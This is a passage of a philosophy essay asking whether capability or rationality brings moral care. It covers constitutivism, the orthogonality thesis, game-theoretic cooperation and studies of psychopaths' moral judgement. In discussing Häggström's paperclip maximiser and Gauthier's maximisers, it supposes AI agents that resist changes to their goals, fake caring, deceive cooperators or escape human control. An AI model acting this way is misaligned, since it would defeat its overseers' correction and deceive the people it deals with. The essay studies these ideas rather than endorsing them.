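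Smith now thinks his defence of convergence failed. He imagines two excellent philosophers, Shinger, a utilitarian, and Shcanlon, a contractualist. Each has examined the other's premises, found grounds for rejecting them, and arrived at a coherent set of beliefs and desires. To say which of them, if either, is an ideal reasoner, we would have to know whose premises deserve belief. That depends on what is really desirable, which is what the convergence of ideal reasoners was supposed to settle. In 1994 Smith had said that people who went wrong were guilty of group-think or intellectual arrogance. He now admits he could not identify these faults without assuming an answer to the question at issue.

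### Smith's argument from agency

Smith still thinks that moral requirements are requirements of reason, and has a new argument that starts from the nature of agents rather than from anybody's moral opinions. Some kinds of thing come with a standard for judging their members. A parasite gets its nourishment from a host at the host's expense, so one parasite can be better than another, *as a parasite*, if it does this more successfully. An agent forms beliefs about how to satisfy its desires and acts on them, and Smith thinks that agents also have a standard of this kind. The best possible agent *robustly* does what it has most reason to do, both in its actual situation and in any other it might have been in.

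Smith then compares two accounts of what such an agent wants. On a Humean account, it has whatever desires it started with, made coherent, along with full knowledge of how to satisfy them and a capacity for self-control. Smith thinks this agent's success would be fragile. It may want one thing now and something incompatible next year, so its earlier self spoils its later self's plans. Other agents may also get in its way, unless their desires happen to fit with its own, it can dominate them, or it never meets them.

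On the account Smith prefers, every ideal agent has two further desires, both for their own sake. It wants all agents to have the capacity to gain knowledge and satisfy their desires, which Smith shortens to wanting everyone to "be helped". It also wants not to interfere with anyone's use of this capacity, except when that use would itself interfere with someone else's. Ideal agents live among others like themselves, so they don't obstruct one another. *The Ethics of Agency* continues this line of thought. There Smith (2025) argues for a pair of moral principles that have to be weighed against each other, one similar to a deontological principle, the other to a consequentialist one. (Deontological theories hold that some acts are wrong even when they would have the best results.)

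If the argument works, an ideal agent would have a good reason to warn the villagers, because serious illness or death would limit what they could pursue. The agent would also want everyone to be helped as an end in itself, which is close to moral care. Smith reaches these conclusions without assuming any non-natural facts.

Michael Bukowski objects that the argument relies on premises nobody can defend. He adds that even if ideal agents had these desires, Smith's account of reasons couldn't show that the desires matter for the rest of us. *Functional Constitutivism's Misunderstood Resources* replies that Smith has the means to answer both objections, although it offers only a limited defence of his view.

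The step from robustness to concern for everyone seems the weakest part of Smith's argument. An agent that wants to avoid conflict with its future self could make sure that its desires never change, so that no later self would have different wishes to respect. It could deal with other agents by becoming too powerful for them to obstruct. Smith counts power as a fragile solution because the agent might have been weaker. But concern for everyone seems open to the same objection, because the agent might also have found itself among agents who were less than ideal.

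Smith replies that other agents who lacked the desire not to interfere would recognise the lack as a fault and use self-control to leave the agent alone. This assumes that they have a reason not to interfere regardless of what they want, which Humeans deny. Agents would certainly succeed more reliably if everyone had such a reason, but that gives us little reason to believe Smith's theory.

### From one's own humanity to everyone's

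Christine Korsgaard also starts from what it takes to act for reasons, but she doesn't need the idea of a perfect agent. Her argument in *The Sources of Normativity* (1996) goes roughly as follows.

1. Human beings can step back from a desire and ask whether to act on it. To answer, they need reasons.
2. They get their reasons from their *practical identities*, the descriptions under which they value themselves. A nurse on the night shift has a reason to look in on a patient that a passing visitor does not have.
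3. A person can give up almost any particular identity. But someone with no practical identity at all would have no reason to do one thing rather than another.
4. People need practical identities only because they are reflective beings who need reasons in order to act. Korsgaard calls this their humanity.
5. Whoever treats any of her identities as a source of reasons must therefore value her own humanity, on pain of inconsistency.
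6. Reasons are public. If my humanity makes my needs count, they count for you as well as for me, and yours count for me.
7. Whoever acts for reasons must therefore value everyone's humanity.

The conclusion is very ambitious. If it is true, any reflective agent that values anything is already logically committed to valuing other people, and could discover this commitment through clear thinking alone.

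The step to valuing one's own humanity is doubtful. The nurse must be a reflective being to value her work, but she also needs a working heart, and she need not value her heart as anything more than a means. Korsgaard would say that humanity is different because it confers value on our ends, while a heart only keeps us alive to pursue them. But something can confer a status without having it, as a registrar can marry people without being married.

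The step to other people is harder still. Korsgaard supports it with Ludwig Wittgenstein's argument that there can't be a language that only one person could understand. She thinks reasons are like meanings in this way, so we can't help responding to one another's. If I am tormenting you, you can ask how I would like it if someone did the same to me. She thinks I would dislike it and also think that my tormentor had a reason to stop, so I would have to admit that I have the same reason to stop tormenting you.

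But a consistent egoist need not think that his tormentor would have a reason to stop. He can say that each person has a reason to escape their own pain. He can understand another person's reason without sharing it, as a chess player can understand why her opponent wants to save his queen and still take it. Wittgenstein's argument may show that reasons must be intelligible to others, but to establish moral care, Korsgaard also has to show that one person's reasons give other people reasons to act.

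In a commentary published with Korsgaard's lectures, G. A. Cohen described a Mafioso who values himself as someone who lives by a code of strength and honour, and who feels as bound by it as a decent person feels bound by morality. Cohen concluded that, on Korsgaard's account of obligation, this man would be obliged to do terrible things. Korsgaard accepted that the code gives him obligations that are real in a sense, but said that he would give it up if he reflected far enough, because it conflicts with the value of humanity. Her reply depends on her argument that valuing his own humanity commits him to valuing everyone's.

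### Shmagents

Constitutivists, such as Smith and Korsgaard, derive reasons from what it takes to be an agent. They often compare acting to playing chess. Someone who moves the pieces without trying to checkmate anyone isn't really playing chess, so anyone who plays chess has checkmate as an aim. If acting has an aim of this kind, then everyone who acts has that aim, whatever else they want.

David Enoch objected to this strategy in "Agency, Shmagency" (2006). Suppose constitutivists prove that only those who value humanity count as agents. Someone who does not value humanity can reply that he is then not an agent but a *shmagent*, which is very like an agent but lacks the aims that supposedly constitute agency. He still moves around, makes plans and gets what he wants. To show that he is making a mistake, constitutivists would have to give him a reason to be an agent rather than a shmagent.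 Similarly, the rules of chess don't give someone a reason to checkmate an opponent if he has no reason to play.

The usual reply is that agency, unlike chess, is inescapable. Luca Ferrero points out, in "Constitutivism and the Inescapability of Agency" (2009), that we can leave a game of chess to consider whether to continue it, but can't leave agency to consider whether to be agents. Weighing reasons is something agents do, so whoever asks for a reason to be an agent is already one. Enoch responded in 2011 that inescapability doesn't give the aims of agency any authority. If a prisoner had to play chess for the rest of his life, he might still have no reason to play well. And a shmagent need not ask for reasons at all.

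The constitutivist reply has some force when a person is wondering what to do, because she has to deliberate, and telling herself that she might have been another kind of creature doesn't help. But if we are asking what a very capable truth-seeker would be like, we only need to know whether a shmagent could be extremely good at finding things out. We don't have to persuade it of anything, and the constitutivists' arguments give us no reason to think a shmagent couldn't be good at this.

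The reply also depends on what agency requires. Anything that inquires deliberately presumably has beliefs and aims, and chooses means that seem to suit its aims. A truth-seeker may well have to be an agent in this thin sense, but so is the indifferent agent at the well, so thin agency doesn't guarantee care. If agency also requires valuing everyone's humanity, it does guarantee care, but then we can't assume that a truth-seeker has to be an agent.

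### Two kinds of intelligence

Greater capability might make an agent rational in the more demanding sense even if agency alone does not. Philosophers have debated this mostly in connection with artificial intelligence. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, distinguish two meanings of "intelligence". *Instrumental* intelligence is skill at achieving given goals. *General* intelligence, which people have, also includes the ability to move between narrower and wider views of a problem and to reflect on the goals themselves.

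They illustrate the difference with an army. A foot soldier has orders and looks for good ways to carry them out. The general has to keep working out what the problem is as the battle changes, and may decide to lose the battle to win the war. Similarly, an adult playing chess with a small child may realise that the point of the game is for both of them to enjoy it, and let the child win.

Müller and Cannon use this distinction against a familiar argument for the danger of AI. Its premises are that a superintelligence would escape human control and that the orthogonality thesis is true. They think the first premise requires general intelligence, while the second is true only of instrumental intelligence. A chess computer would be a threat only if it could think beyond the board and notice, say, that more electricity would help it win. They doubt that its thinking would then stop at ways to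 win. They find it arbitrary to suppose that an AI that plays Go could realise that it could win by robbing a bank and bribing its opponent, but not that some things are more important than winning at Go.

A person raised to care only about counting grains of sand could reflect on this goal and change it, so Müller and Cannon expect that a superintelligence could too. They consider four ways to deny this: intelligent agents can't reflect on their goals, can but wouldn't, would reflect but never revise them, or would revise them but not act on the revised goals. They say all four conflict with the fact that people sometimes reflect on their goals, revise them and act accordingly.

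People revise their goals, but this shows only that some generally intelligent agents do so, not that all would or that their new goals would be kinder. Müller and Cannon also consider an AI that sees that it should pursue different goals but lacks the motivation to change them. They call this "a possibility", though one that raises significant questions. They are modest about their conclusion and accept that a merely instrumental AI could do enormous damage if people designed or used it badly.

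Bostrom anticipated some of this. He says his thesis concerns intelligence and not rationality, because philosophers often use "rationality" for something more demanding. His example is Parfit's man who is indifferent to pain on future Tuesdays. Bostrom takes no position on whether this man is irrational, but says he could have "impeccable instrumental rationality", and therefore great intelligence, even if he lacked some sensitivity to objective reasons that full rationality requires. Bostrom wants to work out what powerful systems would do, and a system that fails a philosopher's test of rationality may still be very powerful.

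The caveat makes the thesis compatible with everything Kant or Korsgaard says about full rationality, but critics object that it also makes the thesis much weaker than people assume. Müller and Cannon argue that the narrowed thesis is true but no longer applies to the agents people worry about. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* objects that people defend the modest claim that an intelligent and uncaring AI is possible in theory, then rely on a much stronger claim that makes hostile AI seem likely. This second objection is fair, but it doesn't help show that capability *guarantees* care, since a single possible exception would refute that.

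### Judging a new goal by the old one

Häggström thinks an AI could have every cognitive ability that people have, including the ability to reflect on its goals, and still keep a terrible one. His example is the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary superintelligence whose only final goal is to produce as many paperclips as possible. Suppose something prompts it to wonder whether preserving ecosystems would be a better goal. It needs a standard for comparing the two goals, and because it has not changed its goal yet, that standard is still the number of paperclips. It therefore compares how many paperclips would result from adopting each goal, and its current goal will nearly always lead to more.

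Writers on AI call this tendency goal integrity, or goal-content integrity. It applies only to final goals, so the paperclip maximiser would still give up a plan to mine iron in one place if it found better ore in another. J. Dmitri Gallow's "Instrumental Divergence" (2025) gives the idea some support. Gallow uses decision theory to ask what an agent would tend to do if we knew nothing about its desires and treated them as picked at random. He finds that such an agent would be biased towards preserving its desires, but he does not find several of the other tendencies that Bostrom predicted.

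Häggström describes one case in which the paperclip maximiser would change its goal. A more powerful AI captures it and orders it to care about ecosystems. If it refuses, its captor will smash it and destroy every paperclip it can find. If it obeys, its captor will make and maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips, as big as Sweden's highest mountain. The paperclip maximiser works out that obeying leads to more paperclips, so it rewrites its goal.

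Suppose now that the captor may be bluffing, and let *p* be the paperclip maximiser's credence that the captor will do what it says. If the captor is bluffing, the paperclip maximiser can make 10²⁰ paperclips by refusing and none by obeying. Obeying then has the higher expected value only when *p* × 10¹⁷ is greater than (1 − *p*) × 10²⁰, which requires *p* to be above about 0.999. The paperclip maximiser might calculate all this correctly and preserve ecosystems without giving any weight to the frogs.

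The same reasoning applies to the well. If someone offered the indifferent agent a pill that would make it care about the villagers, it would judge the pill by what it wants now. It would foresee that the pill would lead it to spend time and effort on warnings, which it does not currently value. It would refuse the pill unless there was some reward for taking it.

Müller and Cannon might say that an agent like this lacks imagination. Häggström thinks it simply knows what it wants, and compares it to a heroin addict who robs his mother to pay for his next shot. He suggests that people change their goals so readily because they are confused about what their goals are. This explains some midlife crises, but it can't explain cases where people gain a goal they didn't have before, as when a father comes to love an adopted child.

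### How far the argument is circular

The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why a superintelligent paperclip maximiser could not see that preserving ecosystems was a better goal by some more fundamental measure of value, and switch to it. Häggström answered that the real goal of an AI that switched would have been something like making paperclips until it found a worthier goal, not maximising paperclips. He later conceded that this answer "has a bit of circularity to it", because it depends on final goals being stable, which his Moral Realism Tall Order would put in doubt.

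The concession matters because the argument treats a change of goal as something the agent chooses, and people don't usually acquire goals this way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions Elijah Millgram's suggestion that unexpected pleasures can reveal reasons that have nothing to do with what we wanted before. A man who takes up gardening only to please his wife may find after a year that he loves it, without ever having asked whether loving it would serve his earlier goals. If moral insight changed an agent's desires in a similar way, the agent would have no chance to reject the change for conflicting with its present goal.

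Goal integrity could still make a difference before an agent's goals change. If the paperclip maximiser predicted that studying ethics would make it lose interest in paperclips, it would have a strong reason not to study ethics. But this reason presupposes that ethical insight can change an agent's final goals, and in that case an agent might have the insight before it thought of protecting its goals. The argument from goal integrity therefore shows that an agent will rarely choose new final goals if reasoning doesn't produce them directly, but it can't rule out that reasoning sometimes does.

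An agent might choose moral motives if it already had a suitable desire. Bostrom lists several exceptions to goal integrity. An agent might adopt the goal of keeping its promises, and let others verify this, because nobody would make deals with it otherwise. It might drop a goal that took up a lot of memory and rarely affected what it did. Most relevantly, it might have a final goal about its own goals, such as a wish to become the sort of agent that acts from compassion.

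Many people hope to become kinder, or would at least be ashamed to discover that they were cruel, and reflection can change them partly because they start out this way. A paperclip maximiser doesn't start out with these attitudes. If it read everything that people have written about compassion, it might understand very well why they want to be compassionate, and use that understanding to get them to make paperclips.

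## Links that depend on an agent's interests, sympathies and history

A paperclip maximiser that felt no compassion might still treat people well while it needed their help. Other capable agents might behave decently, or even care about others, because of what they already feel or how they became intelligent. None of these explanations requires moral truths, or moral judgements that motivate by themselves, but a capable agent might lack the needs, feelings or history that they rely on.

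### Cooperation without kindness

Hume describes two farmers whose corn ripens a day apart. Both would gain by helping each other harvest, but they have "no kindness" for each other. The farmer whose corn ripens second expects no help in return, so he gives none, and both lose their harvests. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* treats this as an early version of the prisoner's dilemma, although the players in that game usually choose at the same time.

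| | The other farmer helps | The other farmer doesn't help |
|---|---|---|
| He helps | 3 | 0 |
| He doesn't help | 5 | 1 |

A selfish farmer gets more by not helping, whatever his neighbour does, so two selfish farmers get 1 each when they could have had 3 each by helping each other.

If they face the same choice every year, they may do better. Suppose each farmer helps until the other fails to, and after that never helps again. Let *d* be the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 for how much a payoff next year counts compared with the same payoff now. Helping every year is worth 3 + 3*d* + 3*d*² and so on, which comes to 3/(1 − *d*). A farmer who stops helping gets 5 this year and 1 in every later year, which is worth 5 + *d*/(1 − *d*). Helping is worth at least as much if

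3 ≥ 5(1 − *d*) + *d*,

which means that *d* must be at least 0.5. At 0.9, helping is worth 30 and cheating 14. At 0.2, helping is worth 3.75 and cheating 5.25. (The farmers must not know which year will be their last. If they did, neither would help in that year, so neither would have a reason to help in the year before, and so on back to the start.)

Greater capability could make an agent more cooperative in this way, since an agent that can plan for decades has more reason to protect its reputation than one that thinks only about tomorrow. But capability can also change the payoffs. Suppose one farmer acquires enough machinery and hired men to take 4 every year, whatever his neighbour does. Taking is then worth 4/(1 − *d*) to him and cooperating is worth 3/(1 − *d*). Taking is worth more at every discount factor below 1, so patience can't make him cooperate.

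A clever agent might also cheat without anyone noticing. If the neighbour notices each act of cheating with probability *q*, cooperating is in the agent's interest only when *d* is at least 1/(1 + *q*). That threshold is 0.5 if the neighbour always notices, but about 0.91 if he notices one time in ten. If he never notices, cheating is always in the agent's interest.

Self-interest of this kind produces good behaviour but not care. A farmer who helps because helping is worth 30 will stop when something else is worth 31. He also behaves well only towards those who can help or harm him. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractarianism* describes this limited scope as a standard objection to theories that base justice on mutual advantage, since they threaten to exclude animals, severely disabled people and the global poor.

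### Gauthier's constrained maximiser

Hobbes imagined a "Foole" who asks why he should keep an agreement once the other party has done its share. In *Morals by agreement*, Gauthier (1986) answers by comparing two kinds of people. A *straightforward* maximiser always does whatever is best for himself. A *constrained* maximiser keeps to fair terms with people who are disposed to do the same, even when he could gain by cheating. Gauthier argues that constrained maximisers can do better than straightforward ones if there are enough of them and they can usually tell the two kinds apart.

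Suppose the farmers' payoffs apply, half the population are constrained maximisers and half are straightforward maximisers, and people meet at random. When two constrained maximisers meet, they recognise each other and cooperate 90% of the time, and otherwise neither cooperates. If straightforward maximisers fool constrained ones 10% of the time, the constrained maximisers average 1.85 and the straightforward ones 1.2. If they fool them half the time, the averages are 1.65 and 2. Constrained maximisers do worse on average once they are fooled more than 36% of the time, a rate that a very capable deceiver might well achieve.

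MacIntosh's *Two Gauthiers?* sets out the next step of the argument, in which Gauthier thinks that if it is rational to acquire this disposition, it is also rational to act on it. Many philosophers doubt this. Once the neighbour has brought in my corn, my disposition has already done me all the good it can this year, and acting on it now means spending a day in his field for nothing.

Anita Superson has pointed out that even if Gauthier is right, his argument supports acting morally but not having any particular motive for it. Gauthier also accepted, in a 1983 Tanner Lecture, that a *lone* egoist would "pass rational scrutiny". He thought the problems with egoism arose when egoists had to deal with one another. An agent powerful enough to ignore everyone else would be in much the same position as the lone egoist.

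Self-interest can lead to real care when other people can see an agent's motives. In *Passions within Reason* (1988), the economist Robert Frank argued that emotions such as guilt and love can benefit the people who have them because others can see them. We would rather go into business with someone who would feel terrible about cheating us than with someone who has calculated that honesty is profitable this year. If others could read its motives, a selfish agent would have a reason to take a pill that made it care about them, though it would have a better reason to learn to fake caring if it could.

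### Sympathy and how far it spreads

Hume thought that most people were kinder than his two farmers, and that in nearly everyone the kind feelings taken together outweigh the selfish ones. He explained much of this kindness by *sympathy*, a process that passes feelings from one person to another. We notice the signs or causes of someone's feeling and form an idea of it, and the idea becomes so lively that it turns into the feeling itself. Hume says he would be distressed just to see the assistants laying out bandages and heating the irons before a terrible operation.

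Learning more can make a sympathetic person care more. A visitor to a surgical operation who didn't know what the irons were for would not be distressed by them. But the idea of the patient's pain must also turn into a feeling, and this is not a step in reasoning. A truth-seeker could form a perfectly accurate idea of the pain without being distressed by it. Hume also thought that we wish well to those we love only because nature made us that way, and he saw no contradiction in a creature that wished misery on those it loved.

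Sympathy is stronger towards people who are near us or like us. Hume thought we correct for this in our moral judgements by taking a more general point of view, much as we allow for distance when we judge the size of a faraway tower. He admitted that our feelings don't always follow the correction.

In *The Expanding Circle* (1981), Peter Singer gives reasoning a larger role. He thinks natural selection gave our ancestors some concern for their relatives and for those who returned favours. Once they could talk, they had to justify themselves to one another. A hunter who wanted the biggest share of the meat had to give a reason that others might accept, not just "because it's me". People who accept that their own interests count for no more than their neighbours' can then ask why their neighbours' interests should count for more than a stranger's. Singer compares reasoning to an escalator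 because it may carry us further than we meant to go.

Suppose ten people drink from the well and an agent cares about only one of them, an old friend whose safety it values at 1. Giving a warning subtracts 1, so its expected value is *p* − 1, which is never more than 0. If the agent then decides that the other nine matter just as much as its friend, the expected value rises to 10*p* − 1, the same as for the caring agent in the first section. Deciding that all ten matter equally would change nothing for the indifferent agent, which already values each of them at 0.

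Even an agent that cares about someone could remove the inconsistency by caring less about that person instead of more about others. The Stoic philosopher Epictetus noticed that when a neighbour's child dies, we say that this is human life, but when our own child dies, we cry out in misery. He advised us to remember how calmly we took the neighbour's loss and try to take our own the same way. His advice is as consistent as Singer's. Most people find it chilling because they love their children, which makes them more willing to widen their concern than to give it up.

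Sympathy therefore leads to moral care, and reasoning can extend that care to more people, but only if the agent already cares about somebody.

### What knowledge does for a motive

Knowledge improves the conduct of people who already want to do right, because they can then see what their good intentions require. In 1848 and 1849, the commissioners in charge of London's sewers tried to protect the public from cholera, which they blamed on foul air, by flushing stinking sewers into the Thames. Many Londoners drank from the river, so the flushing probably made the epidemic worse. In 1854 the physician John Snow traced an outbreak in Soho to a water pump in Broad Street and persuaded the parish to remove its handle, though the outbreak was already fading by then. The commissioners may have wanted to save lives as much as Snow did, but he better understood how cholera spread.

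An agent that wants to do whatever is right can also learn from moral argument. If it has always ignored foreigners and then hears a good argument that their suffering matters as much as anyone's, it will start helping them. Someone who only loves her neighbours might accept the same argument and carry on as before. This is an advantage of the desire to be moral, even if Smith was right to call that desire a fetish when it is a person's only moral motive. By itself, the desire produces right conduct, or at least conduct the agent has good grounds to think right. It may also lead to care, if the agent comes to want to help foreigners for their own sake. But the desire can make a person with false moral beliefs more dangerous, because she will follow them conscientiously.

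Knowledge is just as useful to people with terrible aims as to people with good ones. During the Second World War, members of the Japanese army's Unit 731 used their knowledge of how cholera and typhoid spread to contaminate wells in Chinese villages with the bacteria. A health officer uses the same kind of knowledge when deciding to close a contaminated pump.

Knowledge can be as useful to a cruel agent as to a caring one. Suppose each agent at the well begins with a credence of 0.05 that the water is contaminated, and can have it tested by a laboratory that never makes mistakes. Without the test, a warning has an expected value of −0.5 for the caring agent, so the agent doesn't give one. With the test, there is a 0.05 chance that the agent will learn of contamination and give a warning worth 9, so the test is worth 0.45. Now suppose the cruel agent can send thirsty travellers to the well,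 which has a net value to it of 9 if the water is contaminated and −1 if it is not. The test is worth 0.45 to the cruel agent too. It is worth nothing to the indifferent agent, unless that agent is curious.

### Railton's common root

Sensitivity to evidence and concern for others might also come from the same upbringing. Railton's *Ethical Learning, Natural and Artificial* (2020) defends the link between them that Dung describes. If they have a common origin, as Railton suggests, it might be hard to remove an agent's ethical sensitivity without badly damaging its intelligence.

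His argument begins with infants. An infant has to trust her eyes and memory before she has any evidence that they are reliable, because she needs them to gather the evidence. She also has to trust the people around her before she knows whether they deserve it, or she would learn very little from them. Experience later makes her more selective. By their second year, children will try, without encouragement or reward, to help a stranger who has failed at a task. At three or four, they will resist an adult's rule if they think it is unduly harmful or unfair.

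Children must also learn to see things from other points of view. Foraging animals seem to form maps of their surroundings that are not centred on themselves, and Railton thinks children do something similar with people. At first this may only help a child predict what others will do. But a child who can represent what her brother wants, and how he will feel when she takes his toy, has much of the information she needs to treat him well.

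Railton thinks adults' moral judgements also use this general ability to understand people. He asks his students about a runaway trolley that will kill five workers. In one version, they can save the five only by beckoning to a large man across the track, who will step in front of the trolley and stop it. Between 60% and 70% say they should not beckon. In another version, they can wave the five workers off the track, but a sixth man will see them waving, step onto the track and die. Between 70% and 90% say they should wave. Most say they would trust a roommate less if he had beckoned, but not if he had waved. Railton suggests the students judge an act partly by asking what sort of person would do it. He calls these classroom polls only suggestive.

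The hardest cases for Railton are clever manipulators, who understand people well and use that understanding against them. He grants that they can succeed for a long time, but says that exploiting a community that shares knowledge is different from building one. As far as anyone knows, no human community has consisted mostly of people who play games of trust as manipulators do, and he thinks communities learn most when they are furthest from this. His example is self-driving cars, which would learn to drive safely much faster if they pooled their data than if each used its data to gain an advantage over the rest.

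This argument works well for communities but less well for a single agent. A manipulator can learn chemistry from books by honest chemists without being honest himself. Railton says that from the perspective of learning, people seem more valuable as partners than as "peons or fodder", and that superintelligent machines should be able to see this. But a machine, like the farmer who can take 4 every year, might learn more by taking what it wanted from people than by working with them.

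### Understanding morality and being moved by it

Dung replies to Railton, as he does to Müller and Cannon, that an agent might be excellent at working out what it ought to do and not want to do it. Railton says that an artificial system could work out what others feel without feeling it, and could give "intrinsic weight" to their goals when it decides what to do. A manipulator works out someone's goals, which is an epistemic achievement, without giving them intrinsic weight, which is a motivational one and very close to moral care.

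Dung says that to undermine the orthogonality thesis, one would have to show that an agent needs certain final goals to have or acquire certain abilities. He thinks Railton's argument does not attempt this. That seems slightly unfair, because Railton counts curiosity and a willingness to trust and cooperate among what a learner starts with, and these are at least partly motivational. If Railton is right, an agent that wanted nothing would learn very little.

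But learning may require little concern for others. An agent could cooperate with everyone at first because that is a good way to find things out, then stop once it had learned enough. Human toddlers seem to have warmer motives, since they help strangers for no reward, and in their case the common root may well produce care. For an artificial agent, Railton's account supports good behaviour more directly than it supports care. He says such an agent could, much like a corporation, negotiate fair terms with us and keep to them without having emotions like ours.

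### Values that evolved with intelligence

Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, argues that intelligence requires values because no agent could examine every possible course of action. Even chess, with about 30 possible moves at each of about 60 turns, has some 4 × 10⁸⁸ possible sequences, more than the number of particles in the universe. An intelligent agent therefore needs some way to pick out what is relevant, and he thinks values do this. Natural selection gave animals their values together with their intelligence. An animal that tastes something bitter spits it out without first considering everything that might happen if it swallowed. Heylighen concludes that evolved intelligence is "inherently value-laden".

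This is plausible, but by "values" Heylighen means systematic preferences of any kind. A fox that notices every rustle in the grass has values in this sense, and they lead it to kill voles. He also says natural selection promotes selfishness, so that at the most basic level an organism cares only about its own survival and that of its offspring. If he is right, evolution explains why intelligent animals want things, but not why they would care about strangers. Other parts of our history, such as long childhoods and a need for one another's help, would have to explain that.

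Heylighen thinks that language models, AI systems that learn to continue human-written text, acquire human values in another way. Writers usually condemn murder and theft, so a model that predicts what they would write next will usually do the same. He argues that a model asked to design a very productive paperclip factory would have zero chance of suggesting human flesh as a raw material. This is too strong, since people have also written horror stories, war plans and accounts of how criminals avoided being caught. He is also describing good behaviour rather than care. On his view, these systems have only preferences picked up from people's writing, and no drive of their own.

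### Agents with a different history

Railton and Heylighen describe how intelligence and values come together in creatures with a certain past. This could produce a strong correlation between capability and care in such creatures without making either necessary for the other. For most of history, nearly everything that could fly under its own power also felt hunger, because it was alive. But flying requires energy, not hunger, and an aeroplane gets its energy from fuel. Similarly, learning may require some source of knowledge about other people, but an agent might get that knowledge from recordings of families without ever having needed care itself.

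A correlation can still be good evidence about agents whose history is similar. If nearly all the capable people we had met were kind, we would have some reason to expect the next one to be kind too. We would have less reason to expect kindness from an agent that became capable in some other way, and we could not work out how much less from the correlation in people. Dung suggests that intelligence and goals may depend on each other in humans even if they are independent in AI systems, because different processes may have shaped humans and AI systems. A toddler who helps a stranger has relied on kind people for most of her life, while an agent that learned its chemistry from a library may never have relied on anyone's kindness.

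## Evidence from people and language models

Psychologists have looked for real people like Svavarsdóttir's imaginary Patrick, who agrees that he ought to help victims of persecution but doesn't care. They have looked mostly among offenders with psychopathy, a personality disorder that involves superficial charm, dishonesty, poor impulse control and a lack of empathy and guilt. If some of these people know that they are doing wrong, their knowledge has not made them care. To find out whether they know, researchers need a test of what someone knows about right and wrong, but people can pass or fail the existing tests for reasons other than what they know.

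### Moral rules and conventions

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral/Conventional Distinction* describes one such test, which the psychologist Elliot Turiel devised in the 1970s. An experimenter tells a child about someone who hits a classmate, or who wears pyjamas to school, and asks whether this was wrong. The experimenter then asks whether it would still be wrong if the teacher allowed it, or if it happened at another school. By age four, most children say that hitting would still be wrong because it hurts, but that wearing pyjamas would be fine if the teacher allowed it.

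In 1995 the psychologist James Blair gave a version of this test to ten psychopaths and ten other patients in British high-security hospitals. The psychopaths said that hitting and wearing pyjamas would both be wrong whatever the authorities allowed, although Blair had expected them to treat both as wrong only because of a rule. They also mentioned the victim's welfare less often than the other patients did. Blair suggested that the psychopaths called both acts wrong because they wanted to show the staff they had learned the rules. If so, they may have been able to tell the two kinds of rule apart but chosen not to do so in their answers.

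Aharoni, Sinnott-Armstrong and Kiehl (2012), in *Can psychopathic offenders discern moral wrongs?*, tried to remove the temptation to make a good impression by condemning everything equally. They gave 109 prisoners 16 stories and told them that exactly half described acts that would be wrong even without a rule against them. The prisoners' total psychopathy scores did not predict how well they sorted the stories. The researchers concluded only that there is not enough evidence to say that psychopaths can't know what is morally wrong, which is weaker than saying that they do know.

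Levy (2014), in *Psychopaths and blame*, objects that telling prisoners how many stories belonged in each group made the sorting task easier. He reports that intelligence explained 54% of the variation in their answers, and thinks that clever people can work out how others use the word "moral" without sharing their concerns. Prisoners who scored high on the emotional part of the psychopathy checklist, which covers traits such as lack of remorse, did somewhat worse. Levy's objection would apply even more strongly to an extremely capable truth-seeker, which we would expect to sort the stories perfectly whether or not it cared about anyone in them.

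Turiel's test also may not pick out moral judgements. He took his criteria from philosophers who had tried for decades to define morality and never agreed. And the test was not meant to show whether a judgement is *correct*. The belief that educating girls is wrong in every country, whatever the law says, counts as a moral judgement by these criteria.

### Psychopathic offenders and moral dilemmas

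*Psychopaths know right from wrong but don't care* (Cima, Tonnaer and Hauser, 2010) is the study philosophers most often cite as evidence of real amoralists. It compared 14 psychopathic offenders at a Dutch forensic hospital with 23 other offenders there and 35 men with no convictions. Each man read 21 dilemmas, such as whether to push a large man off a footbridge to stop a trolley that would otherwise kill five people, and answered yes or no to "Would you?" All three groups were more willing to cause harm at a distance, for example by flipping a switch, than with their own hands. The groups' answers did not differ significantly.

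The researchers had some evidence that the psychopaths were emotionally unusual. During a stressful test, the stress hormone cortisol rose in the other two groups but not in the psychopaths. The researchers concluded that people don't need normal emotions to make normal moral judgements, and that psychopaths understand right and wrong but don't care about it.

The conclusion is stronger than the evidence supports. With groups of 14 and 35, the study had an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the true difference was at least about 0.9 standard deviations, which is large. The psychopaths' average approval was higher than the other groups' in 8 of the 11 dilemmas about harming one person to benefit others, though the answers varied too much for this to be statistically significant. The researchers had IQ scores for only 20 of the 37 offenders, so they could not rule out that differences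 in intelligence had hidden a difference between the groups.

Even a much larger study of this kind would show only that psychopaths answer like other people, not that they know right from wrong, because these dilemmas have no agreed right answers. The question "Would you?" is also about what a man would do, not what he thinks is right. The title of another study, *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment*, suggests that these can differ. To check whether the psychopaths were lying, Cima and colleagues asked all the men how important it is to keep promises and not to steal, but a liar would presumably say that it was very important.

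The study gives even less support to the claim that psychopaths don't care, because it did not measure concern for others. The psychopaths had committed terrible crimes, but so had the other offenders, 35% of whom had killed someone, compared with 29% of the psychopaths. Any offender in either group may also have had a moral motive but acted on a stronger one.

*Do Psychopathic Individuals Possess a Misaligned Moral Compass?* (Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld, 2016) combined 23 studies with a total of 4,376 participants. Some studies used dilemmas, and others used tests based on the work of the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg, which score the reasons people give, from low for a wish to avoid punishment to high for an appeal to universal principles. The correlation between psychopathy and unusual moral judgement was 0.14, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.06 to 0.22. We would therefore expect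 someone two standard deviations above average in psychopathy to make moral judgements only about 0.28 standard deviations more unusual than average.

Even this may be too high, since the correlation was 0.18 in published studies and only 0.03 in unpublished ones. The researchers also counted a readiness to sacrifice one person for several as a sign of unusual judgement, which a utilitarian would say is often correct, so the correlation is not with ignorance. The results varied widely between studies, and many participants were students or members of the public with somewhat psychopathic personalities, who may differ from violent offenders.

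Psychopathy was more clearly connected with what people consider morally relevant. In a separate analysis, Marshall and colleagues looked at questionnaires that measure how much weight people give to concerns such as harm, fairness and loyalty. More psychopathic people gave less weight to harm, with a correlation of −0.26, but the researchers could not show that this correlation was stronger than those for the other concerns. The questionnaires partly measure what people care about, so it isn't surprising that people with little empathy answer them differently.

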